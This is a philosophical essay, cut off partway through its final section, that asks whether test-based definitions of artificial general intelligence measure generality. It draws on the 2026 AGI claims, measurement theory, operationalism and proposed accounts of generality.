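# Do operational definitions of artificial general intelligence measure generality?

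## What it means to define general AI by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of intellectual work, unlike a program that plays chess well and does nothing else. Most people who use the term would accept roughly this description, but they disagree about how to recognise such a system. One common answer is an operational definition, under which a term applies when a specified procedure gives a specified result. Under such a definition, a system counts as general if it passes a stated set of tests.

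In September 2026 two executives announced AGI without naming any such test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the release of its model GPT-6 Astra that he believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and noted that the field has no generally accepted empirical test of AGI.

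The term "artificial general intelligence" began without a test. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term when Ben Goertzel was looking for a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he was lukewarm about the phrase at first and learned of Gubrud's article only years later. His circle wanted a name to rally research on thinking machines at a time when many colleagues found the idea eccentric, and they didn't need a test for that.

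The meaning of AGI has since changed. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. The two could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because they have different properties in mind.

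### The parts of an operational definition

A well-known operational definition comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recalls reading it as a beginner in programming. As Brockman retells it, Turing found "intelligent" too ill-defined to work with and put a test in its place: a machine counts as intelligent if a person in conversation cannot tell it from a human. The proposal has four parts, and any operational definition of AGI needs the same four:

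- A target property, which the word stands for. Turing's was intelligence. For AGI it is generality, and researchers disagree about what generality consists in.
- Indicators, meaning the performances that somebody will observe and the conditions of observation. Turing chose conversation.
- A pass mark, the level of performance that suffices. Turing's machine has to do so well that the questioner cannot tell the difference.
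- A person or rule that decides whether a performance reached the mark. Turing gave this job to the human questioner.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and the claim that the makers draw from the result. In the paper's example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Unlike a benchmark, which can just report a score, a definition of AGI has to give a verdict, so it also needs a pass mark and somebody to apply it.

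It is easy to design a test without first defining the property it should measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that guards against this. The designer starts with a background concept, the loose range of things that different people mean by a word, and must settle on one explicit version before building the test. For example, a software engineer who asks about a model's mathematical ability may want to know how accurate it will be in a product, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how closely it resembles a human mind. One test is unlikely to serve both, and "general intelligence" is a looser concept than "mathematical ability".

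The indicators include the test conditions as well as the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls its memory, tools and number of attempts. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, as the AGI Society reports. Under a definition that required 90% on ARC-AGI-3 but did not specify the harness, Astra would have failed with the standard harness and passed with the adapter.

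A pass mark turns generality, which is a matter of degree, into a yes or no. Morris and colleagues, who reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI in 2023, divided systems into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality. Five levels describe a system better than two, but a contract or a bet still needs a cutoff. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that events had not gone that way at all.

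A test needs some way to decide whether a system has passed, but a definition can leave this almost unstated. A computer can mark GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because each question has one right answer. Film scripts can't be marked that way, so a definition that requires a system to write an excellent one relies on judges it doesn't specify.

### The main families of definition

A fixed battery is a set of tests and pass marks written down before the system exists. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). They treat success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality, whereas in forecasting questions on the platform Metaculus, the listed criteria are decisive.

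Other definitions start from the abilities that psychologists say make up human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and combines results on separate abilities into an "AGI Score", where 100% means AGI.

Some definitions of general AI are based on learning efficiency, or how readily a system learns something new. François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, and that such skill does not imply a general ability to reason; *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of learning efficiency, though ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, cautions that even exhausting the benchmark does not prove that a model is an AGI.

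Economic definitions use work as the test instead of an examination. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that the company defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, which is a different target and has no indicator. In March 2026 Huang offered an economic definition with a single indicator, the ability to create a billion-dollar company.

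Defining general AI by expert ruling leaves open which indicators count. A panel, committee or company weighs whatever evidence it finds relevant, so the ruling depends almost entirely on who makes it and what they take "general AI" to mean.

### Constructs and construct validity

All these definitions, apart from some expert rulings, infer a property from a result. A driving test does the same. The licensing authority wants to know whether a candidate will drive safely for years, including in rain, at night and in unfamiliar towns. The examiner cannot observe all that in forty minutes, so he or she watches some turns, a parking manoeuvre and a stretch of main road, counts the faults and infers how safely the candidate will drive. Psychologists call a property like safe driving a construct, which means that people cannot observe it directly and infer it from several kinds of evidence. Construct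 validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

Bean and colleagues list the usual kinds of evidence for validity, each of which applies to a driving test. Content validity depends on whether the route includes all the important parts of driving. Predictive validity depends on whether candidates who do well go on to have fewer accidents. Convergent validity depends on whether the results agree with other measures of safe driving, such as the opinion of an instructor who has watched the candidate for months. Discriminant validity depends on whether the results measure more than something else, such as how well the candidate knows the neighbourhood.

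Validity in this sense applies to a particular interpretation of a score. A forty-minute driving test can be good evidence that someone can handle a car in town but poor evidence that they can drive on a motorway in snow. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from AI. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models were poor at arithmetic with larger numbers at the time, so a model's success on those problems would not predict its success on problems with larger numbers.

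The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validation in 1955. In a passage quoted by Branford and Kraft, they wrote that it is involved whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality "which is not 'operationally defined'". If someone defines "AGI" as success on eight of ten listed tasks and nothing more, then a system that succeeds on eight is AGI, and no further evidence is needed. But hardly anyone would change a law because a program had written one good screenplay and learned one video game. People care about the ten tasks because they expect a system that can do them to do tasks that aren't listed, and that expectation needs support from outside the list.

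Many AI benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a stated and widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks largely useless. The figures don't fully support that conclusion, since a paper without a validity argument may still describe a good test. But readers cannot safely infer what a benchmark measures from its name, especially when the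 name is as contested as "AGI".

### How a definition can fail

An AI system can pass a test of generality without being general, just as a driver who has memorised the examiner's route can pass a driving test without being a safe driver. The simplest cause is data contamination, in which the test questions end up in the model's training data. Developers can also choose training examples that closely resemble the test. Branford and Kraft report that some observers suspect this has happened with the programming benchmark SWE-Bench.

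A system can have the property a test is meant to detect and still fail, just as a good driver may fail a driving test because of nerves or an unfamiliar gearbox. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for models, so a failure may have little to do with the ability being tested. The mismatch is larger in Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and work out how to make coffee. A system without a body fails that test whatever its intellectual range. Whether the failure counts against its generality depends on which property the test is meant to detect. Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities add to generality but are not required for it.

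It can be hard to tell whether a test score understates or overstates a model's ability. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 without the adapter and 99.9% with it, and the scores alone don't show which is more accurate. If the adapter only let Astra keep its own notes, as a human player would, then 62.7% is too low. But if the benchmark is partly meant to test whether a model can hold on to a line of reasoning, then the adapter supplied some of that ability, and 99.9% is too high.

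Sometimes nobody can say whether a system passes, because the criteria are ambiguous or no one has run the test. The AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and for Turing's test it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It may also be unclear which system is being tested. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof and that it then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build Huang's billion-dollar company stays hypothetical until somebody sees such a business, built either by one person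 with a model or by an agent alone. Huang's wording covers both, although they are very different feats.

Fixing one of these faults tends to introduce another. If Marcus and Brundage raised their threshold from eight tasks to ten, they would exclude some systems that shouldn't count as general AI, but also some that should. Very precise criteria, which specify even the harness and the edition of the exam, leave less to dispute but are likely to become outdated sooner.

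### Who relies on these definitions

The errors affect people in different ways. Forecasters who ask when AGI will arrive need criteria that a stranger can apply years later, so a missing verdict is the main problem for them. Parties to a contract may gain or lose money depending on the ruling. AGI was a contractual trigger in OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, but it no longer is. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman, who now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Companies use the word both to set goals and to sell products. Marcus asked whether Huang, whose firm made the chips that trained Astra, had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

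The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to benchmark the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Those requirements do not depend on how general a system is. But a law that attached duties to AGI would need some way to measure it, and an AGI system that failed the test would escape those duties.

All of these users need to know whether an operational definition of AGI measures generality or only performance on the tests it names. Saying that a system passed without being general, or failed despite being general, assumes that generality is something more than passing the test. Operationalists hold that a concept means nothing beyond the procedures used to measure it, and if they are right, neither error can occur.

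## Whether a concept can be nothing more than its test

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman stated operationalism in its strongest form: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Bridgman studied matter under high pressure. The philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) that Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which all the known gauges broke down. Each time he beat his own record, he needed a new way to measure pressure, and no older gauge could check the highest readings.

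Special relativity gave Bridgman another reason to distrust concepts without measurements. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein worked out how an observer would check this and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists would have been ready for that result if they had examined the procedure earlier. He wanted them to do the same with every concept they used, so that no later discovery would surprise them in the same way.

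### Measuring length with a rod and with light

Bridgman's main example is length. To measure a house plot, someone lays a rod along one side, marks where it ends, moves it up to the mark and counts how many times it fits. This is impractical over a large area, so a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, measures the angles to distant points with a theodolite, and calculates the other distances by geometry. Unlike measuring with a rod, this method assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for light beams. For remote stars, astronomers need still more assumptions, such as a link between a star's spectrum and its brightness, and they cannot check the answer with a rod.

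According to Bridgman, measuring length with a rod and measuring it with a light beam are, strictly speaking, operations that define two concepts, "tactual" and "optical" length, which should have separate names. Physicists can use one word because the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both are possible. He regarded the shared word as a convenience, and warned that more accurate instruments might one day show a difference between the two lengths.

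The same reasoning would split AGI into several concepts. Suppose one laboratory tests for AGI with exam questions and another with a year of paid office work. On Bridgman's view, the laboratories have two concepts, even if every system so far has passed both tests or failed both. A new harness would also mean a new concept, so Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with and without the adapter would measure different abilities.

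### Boring's tests and Turing's game

The psychologist Edwin Boring had made a similar claim in 1923, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. The US Army's wartime testing had put the average American's "mental age" at about fourteen, and the public was alarmed. Boring replied that "intelligence is what the tests test" and that the everyday word covers much more. Some army surgeons, for example, scored low on the tests, though nobody doubted their knowledge or skill.

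Boring meant his sentence as a starting point, though it later became a slogan for strict operationalism. The definition was to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He said they could do this by checking how closely test scores correlate with other accomplishments. If intelligence meant nothing beyond the tests, psychologists could not learn more about intelligence from those correlations, only how test scores relate to something else.

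Turing's 1950 paper also seems operationalist at first, since he thought the question "can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. He replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked how well the interrogator would do if a machine took the man's part.

Turing treated success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking, but he did not define thinking that way, since a definition would also have to settle what failure means. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet is so unlike human thought that the machine plays badly. He called the objection a strong one, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. His answer leaves open whether a machine that plays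 badly can think.

### The strict argument

Neither Boring nor Turing held that a test could exhaust a concept. Someone who does hold this can argue as follows:

1. A term has a meaning only if somebody can carry out an operation that shows whether it applies.
2. The term means nothing more than that operation and its result.
3. Two different operations therefore give two different concepts, even if people use one word for both.
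4. A test can track a property, well or badly, only if the property is something other than passing the test.
5. So it makes no sense to ask whether an AGI test tracks AGI.

If "AGI" means passing a certain battery of tests, no fact about a system that passes could show that it isn't AGI. A second battery could not check the first, because it would define a concept of its own. Jané (2024) points out in *Respectful Operationalism, Realism, and Models of Measurement Error in Psychometrics* that a strict operationalist has no need to validate a measure, even a nonsensical one. On this view, defining AGI as the ability to recite a thousand digits of pi would be as correct as any other definition.

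The premise that a test can only track something other than itself is hard to deny. A thermometer's reading can be wrong because it is not the same thing as the temperature. The dispute is therefore about the first three premises.

### Concepts without a direct test

Physicists use many concepts that nobody can measure directly. Bridgman's own examples include the stress inside a solid body and the wavefunction in quantum mechanics. When he complained that general relativity had lost its connection to operations, Einstein answered that a physical theory does not need a separate test for each of its assertions. Bridgman came to accept the weaker requirement that a theory connect with operations somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this position was much like Einstein's.

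The weaker requirement is reasonable for AGI too. A term like "general learning ability" can have a meaning before anyone has a direct test for it, as long as a theory connects it to something observable. Bridgman's complaint would be fair if no possible observation would count for or against a system's having the ability.

### A test that could never be wrong

The philosopher Donald Gillies objected in 1972 that extreme operationalism makes every measurement method automatically valid. This conflicts with how people build tests. Suppose a model passes an AGI test battery, and the battery's developer then discovers that the questions had leaked into the model's training data and writes new ones. Most people would say the developer had corrected a mistake, but a strict operationalist has to say the developer switched to a different concept, and that the model was AGI under the old concept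 and still is.

The operationalist could accept this and prefer the new concept, but the developer needs a reason to prefer it. The obvious reason is that nobody wanted to measure the ability to recall leaked answers. That reason relies on a meaning of "AGI" that goes beyond the old test, and the second premise rules out any such meaning.

Operationalists can allow for some kinds of error. Jané writes X for the observed score and T for the true score. A strict operationalist sets X = T, which leaves no room for error. If a model scores 60, 66 and 72 on three runs of a test, it has three true scores, which aren't very useful for learning about the model. A more relaxed operationalist defines T as the average over all possible runs and adds an error term, E, so that X = T + E. If that average is 66, the three runs have errors of −6, 0 and +6.

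This definition accounts for luck but not bias, because it requires errors to average out to zero. Suppose leaked questions add 20 points to the model's score on every run. The average of 66 includes those points, so the relaxed operationalist has to count them as part of the true score. A realist, who defines T independently of the test, can say that the true score is 46 and that the test overstates it by 20 points. Most worries about AGI tests are about bias, which more runs of the same test would not remove.

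Bridgman retreated from the claim that a concept is synonymous with its operations, writing in 1938 that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in chapter 28 of *Cumulative Record* that the claim "cannot be taken literally" and that nobody had found an equally explicit replacement.

### Cases that nobody has tested

People want to classify systems that have not taken the test, and to predict how tested systems will do on other tasks. Bridgman held that concepts are "undefined and meaningless in regions as yet untouched by experiment". But many ordinary words apply to untested things. A sugar lump in a cupboard is soluble even though nobody has put it in water. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions.

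Rudolf Carnap explained in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37) why it is difficult to define a disposition by a test. Suppose "x is soluble" means "if someone puts x in water, x dissolves". In the formal logic Carnap used, an if-then statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so a wooden match that burned up yesterday without touching water would count as soluble. Likewise, if "x is an AGI" means "if x takes the tests, x passes", then every calculator that has never taken the tests is an AGI.

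Carnap's solution was to replace the definition with what he called a reduction sentence. For AGI it would be:

*If x takes the battery, then x is an AGI if and only if x passes.*

In symbols this is B(x) → (A(x) ↔ P(x)), where B stands for taking the battery, A for being an AGI and P for passing. The calculator no longer counts as an AGI, but it does not count as a non-AGI either, because the sentence applies only to systems that take the battery. A second reduction sentence could cover some of the remaining cases: if x spends a year in an office job, then x is an AGI if and only if the employer is satisfied. But the two sentences together imply that no system will pass the battery and then disappoint its employer. This is a prediction that may be false, so someone who adopts both sentences is making an empirical claim as well as deciding how to use a word.

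Carl Hempel developed the point in *A Logical Appraisal of Operationism* (1954). A term that applies to untested cases has to cover whatever *would* give the right result if tested. Such a term describes a disposition, which is not the same as any set of operations people have actually carried out.

An operationalist could therefore define AGI as the disposition to pass a certain battery of tests. This is an improvement, since people can now be mistaken about a system they have not tested, or one that failed because a server crashed. But the definition still covers only that battery, and people who care about AGI want to know about tasks outside it.

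### Concepts that multiply without limit

If each operation defines its own concept, it is not obvious which changes in procedure are too small to create a new one. Bridgman asked whether someone measuring a moving streetcar should jump on from behind or from in front, and whether the measuring stick's material matters. He thought only experiment could settle which details matter. For an AI test, the details include the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and the time limit, and each combination would strictly define another concept of AGI.

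In 1966 Hempel argued that treating each measuring procedure as defining a separate concept would leave science with endlessly many concepts of length and temperature. It would also defeat one of science's main aims, a simple and unified account of what people observe. Scientists learn about temperature through laws that connect it with pressure, volume and melting points. As they learn more laws, they often change the procedures they started with. They could not do that if the original procedure were the whole meaning of the word.

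Bridgman replied that two procedures may measure the same thing, but that scientists should demonstrate this and not assume it. Agreement between the numbers isn't enough. *Operationism again*, a later contribution to the psychologists' debate, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly, which may both read 37. The agreement means nothing without a concept that relates the two readings. The example was aimed at operationalists, who have no such concept to appeal to, but it also applies to anyone who takes agreement between two AI benchmarks as proof that both measure generality.

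### Operational definitions as research tools

Most philosophers had given up strict operationalism by the middle of the twentieth century, but psychologists kept using operational definitions. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes how undergraduates learn that a researcher who wants to study anger measures loudness of voice or blood pressure instead, though few people would conclude that anger is nothing more than a loud voice.

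The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that the early operationists in psychology worked in much the same spirit, "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Edward Tolman, for instance, measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, but did not deny that hunger is a feeling. In *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, an interview with Sutton (2025), Feest gives the example of implicit memory, which researchers first identified through priming tests. In such a test, people who have recently seen a word may recognise it faster even if they don't remember seeing it. These tests let psychologists study implicit memory before they understood what it was.

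Chang's work on the thermometer explains how a provisional measure can improve when nobody has a correct one to compare it with. His book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) begins from a circle. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter has to know the temperature at each point, and for that needs a thermometer that already works. Scientists got out of the circle gradually:

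1. People started with touch, which let them rank some things as hotter than others.
2. They noticed that the fluid in a glass tube rises when things feel hotter. A tube without a scale could then correct the sense of touch. If someone puts a cold hand and a warm hand into the same lukewarm water, the hands give two impressions but the tube gives one reading.
3. To add numbers, they needed fixed points. Boiling water was an obvious choice, but its temperature varied with the air pressure and even with the vessel. The steam above the water was steadier, so they used that.
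4. They divided the tube into degrees between two fixed points. Mercury and alcohol thermometers then agreed at those points and disagreed in between.
5. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. He preferred air, because instruments that give two values for one temperature cannot all be right.
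6. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature through the theory of heat, without reference to any particular fluid, and physicists could use the theory to correct their gas thermometers.

At several of these stages, people used an existing measure to build a better one, then used the new measure to correct the old. Regnault's comparison gave him a reason to reject some instruments before he had a theory of temperature. It did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, since they could all have been wrong in the same way.

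People can detect a bad measure even where no other instrument works. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were too hot for mercury thermometers because the mercury boiled away and the glass melted. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures and used the shrinkage to build a scale that started at red heat. He later converted this scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, and got 21,877°F for his air furnace.

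The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe Wedgwood's figures. On Wedgwood's scale, silver melted at about four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. The extra fuel and draught could not account for such a jump. Daniell drew on what people already knew about fires and metals, and he was right. Silver melts at about 1,760°F, far below Wedgwood's figure. Chang concludes that the practical meaning of temperature was always broader than any one way of measuring it.

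A critic of an AGI test can argue as Daniell did. If a system passes a battery of office tasks but cannot handle a slightly different office, its users have reason to doubt the battery, even if they have no better test. But the comparison with temperature may be too encouraging. Experimenters could boil water as often as they liked, and different thermometers turned out to respond to one quantity. Nobody has shown that tests of general intelligence in machines will converge in the same way.

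### Keeping the test as the definition

The philosopher Elina Vessonen (2020) proposes a milder view, respectful operationalism. Researchers may define a concept by a test, but they must first check that the test is usable and reflects what people commonly mean by the word. Jané gives the example of a depression questionnaire that asks only for the respondent's age. A strict operationalist has no grounds for rejecting it, but a respectful operationalist would reject it because age is not part of what people commonly mean by depression. The pi-reciting test for AGI would fail for the same reason.

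This removes the silliest definitions without requiring proof that a hidden property exists. It works best where people roughly agree on what a word means, but they often disagree about AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks mainly of the range of things a system can do, while Bach thinks mainly of how efficiently it learns. A test could capture one of these meanings accurately and miss the other.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom went further and defended Boring's slogan itself in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014). They start from the well-established finding that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others. The usual explanation is that a single underlying ability, called *g*, raises all the scores. If so, the tests are reflective measures, meaning that one property causes the scores, and researchers could swap one good subtest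 for another and still measure the same thing.

The paper sets out an alternative, the mutualism model, in which separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. Better memory may help a child learn vocabulary, for example, and a larger vocabulary may then help with other tasks. Test scores would correlate even though no single ability caused them. An overall IQ score would then be a formative measure, an index calculated by adding up its parts, like the Dow Jones average of share prices. Under this model, *g* would not cause anyone to solve puzzles, just as the Dow Jones doesn't cause companies to do well.

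The parts chosen for an index determine what its total means. No selection is uniquely correct, so researchers choose the most useful one, such as the one that best predicts success at school or work. They could include the number of books a person owns if that made the index more useful. If intelligence is an index of this kind, it is whatever the test measures. But if a common cause underlies *g*, this defence fails and Boring's slogan is false by the paper's own reasoning.

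### Borsboom's realism

Denny Borsboom, who co-wrote that defence of Boring, is also a leading realist about measurement. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, since heat makes the mercury expand. Borsboom's two positions are consistent. If no single attribute causes IQ scores, an IQ test does not measure one, and the score is only a useful total.

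On this account, even a strong correlation can't establish validity. Suppose that larger AI models score higher on an AGI battery and also earn more money for their owners. The battery predicts earnings, but both results might come from the amount of training data and not from generality. To show that the battery is valid, a researcher would need to explain how generality produces the answers. The researcher could test that explanation by changing the system's generality while holding its memorised material constant, and checking whether the score changes. This experiment is hard to design without first deciding what generality is.

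Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a statistical model of the differences between people does not by itself describe what happens inside any one of them. To draw conclusions about an individual, researchers have to model the processes in that individual. So even if one factor accounted for most of the differences in score among a hundred AI models, this would not show that any of them contains a general ability.

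Jané prefers respectful operationalism because the evidence that most psychological attributes exist seems too weak to support realism. That caution is reasonable for any particular attribute, but it doesn't justify the strict argument. A person can doubt that generality is a single real property and still see that a test with leaked questions is a bad test of it.

### Writing a definition of AGI

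A strict operationalist who writes an AGI definition has to specify every detail of the test procedure, including the harness, and can then apply the definition without further argument. But a pass supports no conclusion about anything beyond the test. It would be more honest to name the result after the test, as in "passed the 2026 battery", because most readers will take "AGI" to mean more than that.

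On Feest's and Chang's views, a definition should carry a date and leave room for revision. Its author would state which results count against the test, such as a system that passes and then fails at closely related work. Such a definition suits a research programme better than a bet or a contract, because the parties to those will not want the criteria changed partway through, even to improve them.

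Someone who follows Vessonen would ask the people who will use the definition what they mean by AGI, and check the tasks against their answers. If the answers conflict, whoever writes the definition has to choose one meaning and say so. Someone building an index has to state its purpose instead, choose parts and weights that serve that purpose, and show that the total predicts something its users care about. Two indexes with different parts can then give the same system different scores without either being wrong.

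A realist has to do most of the work before choosing any tasks. Under Borsboom's conditions, the definition must name a property that AI systems can really have, to a greater or lesser degree, and explain how that property affects their scores. "Doing well on many tasks" cannot be that property, because it only redescribes the scores the property is supposed to explain.

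## What generality could be

Researchers have proposed at least six properties that the "general" in "artificial general intelligence" might refer to. Some concern what a system can already do, and others how well it learns. Several of these researchers write about "intelligence" and hardly use the word "generality", but each of their accounts gives a reason to call one system more general than another.

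Four imaginary systems make the differences easier to see:

- The bundle is a collection of specialist programs behind one interface. A dispatcher sends each request to the right program, and none of the programs can learn anything new.
- The quick learner knows very little but can pick up almost any skill from a few examples.
- The forgetful expert does most tasks as well as a professional but remembers nothing once a session ends.
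- The uneven mathematician proves theorems that no human can prove and is competent in most other fields, but it often botches ordinary office work. It has a jagged profile, meaning very high ability in some areas together with marked weakness in others.

### Breadth of competence

On the simplest account, a system is general if it does many different tasks well. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the median of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" system the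 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, is Superhuman but narrow.

A Competent AGI has to reach the median on "most cognitive tasks", but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to count or what share of them is enough. "Most" could mean 51%, but they expect the share to be very high, though below 100%. If office work makes up 30% of the tasks, the uneven mathematician is general under a 51% rule but not under a 90% rule. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels and proposes a taxonomy of human cognition from which to choose the tasks.

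The bundle is general if generality means only breadth and its programs cover enough tasks. Morris and colleagues would exclude it because they make the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite, since no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. This requirement is sensible, but it adds a second property to breadth. The quick learner isn't general until it has learned most of the tasks. The forgetful expert is general if most tasks fit into one session, unless learning a skill also means retaining it.

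### Achieving goals across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula. An agent, which may be a program or a person, takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. A chess match can be an environment, and so can a game of guessing coin tosses. The agent's score is

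Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
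- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Full reward in an environment of 30 bits adds about a billionth of a point to the score, while a tenth of the reward in an environment of 10 bits adds about 100,000 times as much. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would therefore score very low, since it can only play chess and chess is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations.

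The bundle scores low for the same reason, while the quick learner scores high. The score doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that even a giant look-up table would be highly intelligent if it succeeded across enough environments. The forgetful expert loses reward wherever success depends on something it has forgotten. Research mathematics and office work are both complex environments, so the uneven mathematician's strength and weakness barely change its score.

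That last result is hard to accept if generality is supposed to matter in offices and hospitals. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another problem is that the weights depend on the choice of reference computer. Changing the computer alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable computer, but a change of only 20 bits alters a weight by a factor of about a million. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that a suitable choice of computer can make any software agent optimal.

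Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is not a usable test, and it has no pass mark for AGI. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. They defend the lack of a test by comparing intelligence with randomness. If someone defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of statistical tests, somebody else could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the concept as well as possible and accept that every test of it will be imperfect.

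### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. The formula has this structure:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [task value × skill level × expected value of (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))].

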